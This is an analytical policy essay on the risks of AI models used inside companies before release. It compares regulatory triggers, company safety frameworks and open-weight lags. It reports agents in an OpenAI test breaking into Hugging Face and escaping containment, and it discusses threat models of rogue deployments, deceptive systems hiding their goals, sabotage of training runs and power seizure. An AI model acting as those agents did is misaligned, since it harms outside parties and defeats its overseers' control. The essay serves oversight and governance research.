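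People could also use such a system to seize power deliberately. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk, but Stix and colleagues think a small group with privileged access to very advanced AI could seize power without them. Narrow access would make this danger worse, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, even though wider access gives more criminals a chance to misuse it.

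Faster AI progress would leave governments less time to respond. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computation. If AI researchers tripled that rate to ninefold a year, progress that now takes a year would take six months. In the two years a government might need to pass a law, efficiency would then improve 81-fold instead of ninefold.

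The scenario shows how a small, privileged deployment could use its affordances to gain scale. By the end, millions of copies may be running across the company and its partners, so the scenario doesn't quite show that a few instances are enough. A few instances might still cause a catastrophe without growing, for instance by sabotaging a power grid, but that is a different argument and depends on how well the grid's owners have protected it.

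### What the evidence favors

Neither side set out its predictions as a list, but their arguments imply different answers to four questions.

| Question | Normal-technology view | Privileged-instance view | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does serious harm begin? | In wide use, once organizations hand over important work | Inside AI companies, perhaps before any release | The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test |
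| Do models have to prove themselves before they get powerful permissions? | Usually, because unreliable systems are bad for business | Often not, because AI companies gain from moving fast | Internal agents could often use an employee's normal tools |
| Do limits on permissions hold? | Well enough, if organizations combine several | Less and less as models improve | METR found small rogue deployments plausible, but not highly robust ones |
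| Does good behavior at low stakes predict good behavior at high stakes? | Mostly, and tests can expose deception | Not if the system is deliberately hiding its goals | METR knew of no real case of an agent taking egregious action for long-term power, but a well-hidden one would look the same |

The evidence so far supports the privileged-instance view on where the danger begins and the normal-technology view on how far it has gone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved somewhat like the robot that steals paperclips. Their developer stopped the tests and changed its systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after the agents had broken into another company.

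Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as deployment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* states that risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". If deployment includes internal use, the attack fits that claim. But slow adoption does little to limit the risks of internal use. A hospital has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and worry about lawsuits before it lets an AI system prescribe drugs, whereas an AI company can give its newest model to its own engineers the same day. The normal-technology argument is therefore much stronger for hospitals and banks than for AI companies.

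The last row of the table shows the central disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organizations to filter out badly behaved systems before trusting them with more. Stix and colleagues imagine a system that passes this filter because it does excellent early work and hides its bad behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that developers can examine a model's internals, and that better AI also improves detection. No evidence yet settles who is right about future systems. Strong defenses around power grids and other critical systems would help either way, since the system in the scenario would still have to get through them.

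### Are four dimensions enough?

Two companies could give their models the same users, tools, memory and number of copies and still face very different risks if the models differ in capability. Giving GPT-2 administrator rights would be dangerous mainly because it might produce a destructive command by accident. A more capable model with the same rights might find an unknown flaw and use it to reach a competitor's network. Sharkey and colleagues treat capabilities and affordances as independent, and recommend more auditing as either increases. Any risk assessment has to include capability, although it describes the model more than the way a company deploys it.

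The four dimensions only partly cover safeguards. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes what the model tends to do, but none of the four dimensions. A helpful-only model and its public version could have the same settings on all four, so an assessor would have to record their safeguards separately.

Speed can probably be treated as part of scale, provided scale isn't reduced to a single number. Suppose an attack requires 100 actions in sequence. At ten seconds per action, it takes almost 17 minutes, so a guard who takes five minutes to respond can interrupt it. An agent ten times as fast finishes in 100 seconds. Ten slow agents may produce as much text per minute as one fast agent, but only the fast agent can complete this attack before the guard arrives.

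Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a different set of dimensions. They rate an agent from 0 to 5 on efficacy, autonomy (how far it can act without outside direction), goal complexity (how well it can break down and pursue complicated goals) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
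| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles show differences that access, affordances, persistence and scale don't capture, such as the gap between a system that can only drive and one that can write contracts, poems and computer code. They are also directly useful for oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for an agent at level 1 of autonomy, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent at level 4. They warn against full autonomy unless the system is well aligned, has limited capabilities and can't affect anything outside a contained environment.

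The scheme doesn't account for the number of users or copies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets the same profile whether one accountant uses it or 100 million people do, and an agent in the swarm gets the same profile as an identical agent working alone. The scheme covers persistence only indirectly, through whether changes to the environment last. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention speed, scale of impact and reversibility as possible additions to their efficacy scores. Their scheme is better for deciding how closely to supervise one agent, but a company about to start 10,000 agents also needs to know who has access to them, what they share and what they leave behind.

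## Whether release still marks a meaningful change

Releasing a model doesn't change its weights. A model that could find unknown software flaws on Monday can still find them after a launch on Tuesday, and the agents inside the company keep the permissions they had. Some researchers therefore doubt that release is the right moment to check for danger. Their reasoning can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

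1. A model's serious risks depend on access, affordances, persistence and scale.
2. Each of the four can reach a dangerous level before release.
3. Release sharply changes only access.
4. Release is therefore a poor marker of risk.

Calling release a "poor marker" could mean that it comes too late, because serious danger begins earlier, or that it changes little. The second premise supports only the first claim, because a model can be dangerous before release and much more dangerous afterwards.

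The first premise leaves out capability, safeguards and outside scrutiny. Adding capability doesn't weaken the skeptical argument, since capability stays the same on release day. But safeguards and scrutiny often change then, so listing only four dimensions understates the importance of release.

### METR's version

In January 2025, METR made the best-known version of the argument, that a safety test just before release does little to stop theft of the weights and nothing to stop employees or agents from doing harm during internal use. METR also considered training harder to undo than public access, because the weights could be stolen.

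METR accepted that testing before release prevents many harms, such as customers using an API for cybercrime, and called it "likely a necessary measure". But it objected to treating an unreleased model as completely safe, and wanted companies to add earlier steps, including forecasting a model's capabilities before training it and testing for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use.

METR also objected to secrecy, arguing that a company that reveals a model only at launch has already exposed the public to risk without people's knowledge or consent. It gave the example of an image generator without safeguards, which can produce realistic fakes of anything. People are easier to fool if they don't know such a model exists, because they have less reason to be suspicious of what they see. But METR granted that secrecy gives some protection against thieves. If so, the publicity around a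 release slightly raises the risk of theft by showing thieves what the weights are worth.

### Danger before release

The second premise holds up well for affordances and persistence. Internal agents could often use an employee's normal tools when METR examined them in early 2026, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages that remained after those agents stopped running.

AI can also run at a large scale before release. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the attack (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Other accounts put the number in the tens of thousands. At the same hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, predicted that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger than the thousand or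 so agents involved in the attack (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). That would mean hundreds of thousands of agents working without any customers. Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI would do the whole research process by the end of 2028.

The premise that release no longer marks a meaningful change is weaker for access, because only release makes access broad. Employees can have very deep access to an unreleased model, including versions that refuse nothing. But harms that need many users, such as mass fraud or chatbots that encourage delusions, can hardly become serious before release. The exception is when a thief publishes the weights, which amounts to a release the developer didn't choose.

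The premise is only that danger can arise before release, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that it sometimes does. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

### How long models stay internal

The longer a company uses a model before releasing it, the longer these risks exist without a launch to draw attention to them. Few exact figures for this period are public. The six months usually given for GPT-4 may have included little everyday use within the company. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's risk report, puts this period at "often months" for the most capable models.

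Some models are never released. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was not meant for release, so a safety check tied to release would never have happened.

Unreleased models can also be extremely capable. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026), the head of Apollo Research, noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a computer-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He also cited Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by late September, up from under 1% in February. At that pace, a model kept inside a company for six months could go from assisting researchers to leading a good part of their work before any customer saw it.

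Stix and colleagues think companies may hold models back for longer, cut back on releases, and keep some systems internal for their whole working lives. Their reason is that a company with the best model can use it to speed up its own research and extend its lead, while selling the model would give rivals the same help. But companies also need revenue to pay for chips, and they don't always hold back. Anthropic opened a model of the Mythos class to the public in June 2026, only two months after it gave the first one to selected partners.

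### What a closed release changes

In a closed release, the public can use a model but the developer keeps the weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares typical internal and external deployments. The table combines that comparison with the four dimensions.

| | Internal use | What a closed release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employees, some of whom can rewrite system prompts and change tool settings | Strangers, through an interface that measures and logs their use |
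| Safeguards | Often reduced, with some models that comply with any request | Refusal training, filters and usage rules |
| Affordances | Company code, and sometimes the power to start training runs | Whatever tools the product includes and customers connect |
| Persistence | Files, notes and code on company systems | Product memory and customers' own records |
| Scale | As many copies as the company can spare chips for | Copies serving customers |

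Access changes most at release, as stated in the third premise, but safeguards also change and are usually stronger afterward. Customers are mostly strangers, so companies train models to refuse their dangerous requests. Employees are easier to hold responsible, and some need a model without refusals for their research. In OpenAI's tests after the attack, the setup used in its public products cut attempts to compromise outside systems by a factor of up to 100.

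Each instance often has fewer permissions after release, too. Kwon and Casper point out that an external chatbot can't run code on the developer's servers, whereas an internal research system might be able to change code that other AI systems depend on.

A release adds safer public copies of a model, but employees can keep using the internal copies with looser safeguards. Suppose 1,000 internal instances each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious damage on a given day, and a release adds a million public instances, each with a 1 in 100 million chance. The average risk per instance falls about 500-fold, but the expected number of incidents doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02 a day. The new safeguards limit the increase, but they don't reduce the risk from the original 1,000 instances.

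Total use also grows, although a company may already have run a model millions of times in training. The variety of uses may grow more, because customers connect the model to systems the developer never tried or imagined. Liu reports one such case, which Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described to the Senate. An AI system directed an attacker towards the network that controlled a water utility's equipment in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. An AI company's engineers would have had no reason to try their model on that network.

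The best-documented serious harm from a released model is an espionage campaign. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes congressional testimony from December 17, 2025, about a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. The group used Claude to spy on about 30 targets, and the model did much of the work autonomously. Without a release, the group would have had to steal the weights or recruit an insider. The jailbreak that led the US government to suspend Fable 5 also became a public concern only after the model's launch.

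That suspension also showed that a developer can largely reverse a closed release, which is part of METR's reason for calling training the less reversible step. But closing an API doesn't recover stolen files, and rivals can keep the answers they have collected. They may use these for distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions distillation as one way Chinese and open-model companies might keep up with the leaders.

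### Outside scrutiny

Release also lets many more people look for a model's faults. Hostile users search for ways around the safeguards, researchers run their own tests, and customers complain when something breaks. Kwon and Casper argue that these signals reach regulators whatever the company chooses to disclose, while internal use produces none. Without these signals, regulators can't determine for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

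The attack on Hugging Face was only a partial exception. It became public because the victim noticed and disclosed it. The agents' message boards during training harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and the public might never have learned of them if OpenAI hadn't published its technical report. At the Senate hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many such incidents.

Outsiders who investigate internal use also depend on the company's cooperation. Common Dreams quotes two experts who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said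 it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers cannot check the conclusions without the evidence. By contrast, anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results without asking permission.

Release also gives testers a more stable target. Customers who build software on a model want it to keep behaving the same way, so companies sell distinct versions. Kwon and Casper expect internal systems to change more continuously, as staff fine-tune them and connect them to other systems. That makes it hard to decide which change should prompt a new test.

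Some of this scrutiny could begin earlier. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must give regulators detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, long before a drug goes on sale. METR designed its assessment of rogue deployments to examine whole companies at regular intervals, regardless of when they release models. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

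These measures could reveal dangerous permissions or weak monitoring, which the public can't see even after a release. They are less likely to reveal what happens when millions of people use a model in ways that no tester considered. Public use can reveal this, but some problems become apparent only after they have hurt someone.

### Open weights

For an open-weight release, the third premise is true only in a narrow sense. The developer changes only access, but anyone with the weights also controls the model's affordances, persistence and scale, as well as its safeguards. The developer can't suspend the model afterwards or make people install a safer version.

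Developers' safeguards may be weak even before anyone tampers with them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this result. But the nonprofit SaferAI also found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

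Epoch AI tested what GLM-5.3 could do with security fixes for the web browser Firefox. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. The model turned them into working attacks that would require only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Open weights have benefits too. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can adapt the models to their needs and collaborate more easily. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack after commercial models refused to help. These benefits are as hard to take back as the risks, since a company can't later cut off a defender who has the files.

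### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, so a closed release can keep the most dangerous capabilities under some control for a while. How long depends on how far open-weight models lag behind, which researchers measure by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap as of December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

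Other estimates cover particular skills or kinds of test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the UK institute's own evaluations. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated public ones from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

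| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

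The private benchmarks may measure the lag more accurately, because developers can tune their models to public tests. If so, the three-month figure understates how far open-weight models trail the leaders. The lag in cybersecurity still seems to be shrinking, since AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a company uses a model internally for two months before a closed release, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release. Anyone can then download an equally capable model five months after the first internal use. A safety check triggered by the closed release would miss the two months of internal use.

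An open-weight release matters most when no equally dangerous model is already available to download. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Raschka's chosen index (337 to Ergo's 323). Criminals probably gained little from Ergo unless it was unusually good at something harmful that a general index doesn't measure.

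### Limited, closed and open-weight release

A limited release to vetted users changes the risks less than any other kind of release. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview added some risk of misuse and theft but did not change the risks of internal use. The main benefit was extra time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues credit the release with letting them find flaws before attackers had similar models.

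Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap. Anthropic says GLM-5.3, which came out about five months after Mythos Preview, was the kind of model it had been preparing for. If so, Uren's claim was premature. It is less clear whether five months was enough time to prepare, since a flaw that has been found still has to be fixed on every affected computer. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

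October 2026 brought so many reports of critical flaws that some called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. Such reports can't show how many attacks the head start prevented.

A closed public release is a meaningful threshold for misuse by strangers and for diffuse social harm, because both risks are almost zero before it. It is a poor threshold for loss of control, because the agents with the most power over the developer's systems are already running by then. The risk of theft also begins earlier and probably rises only somewhat at release, as the weights move to more servers and more people learn what the model can do. The skeptical argument is therefore right that a check at a closed release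 comes too late for some of the worst risks, but it would be wrong to conclude that the check could be dropped.

An open-weight release is a much sharper threshold, at least for a model more dangerous than the ones people can already download. Internal use still carries risks before the release, but afterwards the developer permanently loses control over access, affordances, persistence and scale. Pre-release tests also have to cover more than the model as published. People will remove its safeguards, fine-tune it and connect it to tools that don't exist yet, so a model that passes with its original settings could still become dangerous a year later.

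## Where laws and company policies place the trigger

Every rule about AI needs a trigger, the event that starts a company's obligations. In laws on ordinary products, the trigger is usually the sale. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States applied this approach to AI and then extended it, to different degrees, to models that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026.

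| Rules | Status | Main trigger | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models in effect since August 2025 | "Placing on the market" for models, and also "putting into service" for systems | Disputed, though "putting into service" includes supply "for own use" |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | To "deploy", meaning to make a model available to a third party | Separate duties, some of which begin with "extensive" use |
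| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Same as California | Nearly the same as California |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill introduced September 2025 | To "deploy", meaning to give access "outside the custody of the developer" | Duty to provide material on request, with little to enforce it |

California and New York address internal use most explicitly. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter. The developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others.

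A quarter can be longer than the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Pistillo cites METR's finding that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. If a company starts using a model internally at a random point in the quarter and uses it for two months before releasing it, there is a one-in-three chance that the release will come before the next summary is due.

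New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but both require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York also requires large developers to register every two years, while California protects employees who report dangers.

Under the federal bill, developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. The bill would enforce this by banning deployment, which would not deter a company that never planned to release the model.

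Newer federal proposals could also displace the state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on a proposal called the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz doubted that the draft was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The argument that the AI Act covers internal deployment starts with the Act's definitions. The Act applies to providers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It also applies to anyone in the EU who uses a system, and to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. According to Pistillo, an American company could therefore fall under the Act if its internal agent did research in California and its European staff used the results.

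This argument works for systems, but the duties that matter most here apply to general-purpose models, which the Act covers only once a company has placed them on the market. Those who argue that the Act covers internal models rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles. Under the recital, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal agents need tools and permissions to be useful, so nearly all of them are models built into systems. The European Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market.

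Opponents can reply that "placing on the market" doesn't normally include giving a tool to your own staff. Pistillo grants that stretching the phrase this far would erase most of the difference between it and "putting into service". Recital 97 also makes an exception for a company's own model if it is used only for "purely internal processes" that the company's products and services for others don't depend on, and people's rights aren't affected. An agent that sorts invoices would probably qualify, but one that helps train the company's next commercial model probably wouldn't, because the company sells the result.

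The Act also excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads both exceptions narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from research aimed at a product. By analogy, the scientific exception would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not an agent that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently. The analogy has limits because pure science can also be done on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider.

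The Act's text seems to favor covering agents that help build commercial products. It would be odd for the Act to cover weak internal systems but exempt the most capable ones because they contain general-purpose models. But Pistillo called the question open in May 2026, and companies can't rely on an untested reading of a recital when they plan compliance.

Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market affects how much regulators learn. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a detailed Model Report when a company places a model on the market. When a model stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes. If the argument from Recital 97 succeeds, internal use would count, and the company would presumably have to submit the detailed report as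 well.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses across these rules: unclear scope, assessments that fall behind changing systems, and regulators' lack of information.

The scope is unclear even where a law mentions internal use. Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. A model can also move gradually from experiments to everyday work, so extensive use may have no clear start date.

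Assessments go out of date because internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. Ten successive changes that each improve performance by 5% compound to a 63% improvement.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better than a fixed calendar. It calls for new evaluations when training compute, inference compute or affordances change enough, and it lists "access to additional tools" as a reason to update a Model Report. But the company decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

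A regulator needs to know what a company is running to decide whether the law applies, but often can't demand that information until the law applies. New York's register shows which companies to watch, but not which systems they run internally. The quarterly summaries show more, but they leave out the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. Employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator that a summary is wrong, so New York's lack of whistleblower provisions is a serious omission.

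### What the companies' own policies require

Some companies have set earlier triggers for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 published policies and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. The version that took effect in July was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. Each report covers every public model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The internal models covered include any that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

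Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analyzed. Employees may already be using the model when that period starts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on a review process before internal deployment. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

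GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

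On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause by itself doesn't change what the company's internal agents may do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches the High level must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it and security controls during development. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

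The Critical level became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The changes followed the attack on Hugging Face as well as the Astra results, so the threshold may not have been their only cause.

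In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But the critic thought the framework was a weak commitment because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR compared in December 2025, sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. A model reaches one of the research levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. METR lists the framework among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development, so some of its protections can apply before release.

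### Four alternative triggers

Regulators could avoid relying on release by choosing one of four other triggers:

- A capability threshold starts obligations when tests show that a model can do something dangerous.
- A change in affordances starts them when a company decides to give a system more tools or permissions. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed auditing such decisions.
- Periodic assessment examines the whole company at regular intervals, as METR did in its pilot at four AI companies.
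- A limit on compute or copies starts obligations when use passes a fixed amount, such as a total number of operations spent running the model.

Suppose a company has been running 200 copies of a coding agent nonstop since January 1. The company tested the model beforehand and found it below every dangerous-capability threshold. On March 10, a manager wants to let the agent launch training runs on up to 1,000 chips without asking for approval. The agent could then influence the company's next model, although its own weights would not have changed.

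| Trigger | When a review would start |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Not at all, unless the company retests the agent |
| Change in affordances | Before the manager grants the permission |
| Assessment at the end of each quarter | March 31 |
| Limit of 10²³ operations for running the agent | Mid-October |

The capability threshold doesn't catch this case because the permission doesn't change the model. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is also very high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its AI research plausibly helps double the pace of progress. An agent could sabotage a training run without being able to do either.

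A trigger based on affordances prompts a review when it is most useful, while the company can still refuse to give an agent a permission or attach conditions to it. A reviewer might ask who checks the training data, whether the agent can turn off monitoring, and how much computing power it can use in a day. But if the agent can already launch training runs with an engineer's password, the company may never make a decision that would trigger a review.

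Assessors could discover the password problem during a periodic assessment because they look at how the whole company works. But with quarterly assessments, a permission granted at a random time would go unreviewed for an average of six and a half weeks, and the agent could launch many training runs in that time.

When the company reaches the compute limit depends on what counts towards it. Suppose each copy needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, as in the earlier example with 200 billion active parameters. The 200 copies would then take about 290 days to reach 10²³ operations. The 1,000 chips, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 20% utilization, perform 50 times as many operations per second as the 200 copies. If the limit also counted the training runs that agents launch, the company would reach it about four days after March 10. A limit of 1,000 copies would never apply to this agent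 unless it used its new chips to run more copies.

Existing rules would handle the case unevenly. The EU's Code comes closest to an affordance trigger, but only if the Act covers the agent and the company considers the change material. In California and New York, the company might not report the change to the state until its next quarterly summary. The federal bill's ban on deployment wouldn't apply, because the agent stays in the developer's custody.

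The ranking changes if the company instead installs a much more capable model with the same permissions. The capability threshold might then apply immediately, while a trigger based only on new permissions would miss the change. The triggers therefore work better together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

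### Cost, secrecy, vagueness and research

Reviewing every new permission would take a lot of work. If 1,000 engineers each gave an agent two new permissions a week, the company would have 2,000 weekly reviews. But most permissions are minor, such as access to another folder. If only 1 in 100 let an agent launch training runs, read model weights, change monitoring or create copies, a rule limited to those four would require 20 reviews a week. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models and that rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

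Competition makes the delay harder to accept, because a company that reviews its agents carefully may fall behind one that doesn't. This is a reason to prefer laws to voluntary policies, since a law can impose the same delay on every company it covers. It can't do so for companies in other countries, so the argument for laws is weaker but still holds.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. A regulator that knows how every leading model works could leak that information or become a target for spies. Other industries have found ways to manage this risk. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a redacted report, while the board and sometimes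 regulators would get the full one.

However, confidential access doesn't guarantee that auditors get an honest picture. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and don't consider the top two feasible yet. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so early audits might catch careless companies more reliably than dishonest ones.

Vagueness is a problem for capability thresholds as well as for words like "extensively". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. A limit on operations is much more precise, but it might catch a harmless agent that summarizes documents all year and miss a dangerous one that runs for an hour. A list of specific permissions is a reasonable compromise,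 because a company can usually tell whether it has allowed an agent to launch training runs. To catch gradual change, the law could also require companies to compare each system with the version they last assessed instead of the previous version.

The hardest objection to answer is that reviews would burden ordinary research. Researchers constantly modify models, remove safeguards and try new tools, so a review before each experiment could slow safety work as much as product development. Exempting all research would avoid this burden but leave out some of the most dangerous activity. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a cybersecurity test, the kind of work that the EU's exception for testing before a system goes into service might have covered.

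An exemption could instead depend on what an experiment's agents can reach. A small model on an isolated machine would need no review, while thousands of agents with hacking skills and a shared internet connection would need one, even if the company called the work a test. Someone would still have to check that the machine was isolated rather than rely on the company's answer. OpenAI, for example, would probably have reported that its agents had no internet access, because it hadn't given them any.
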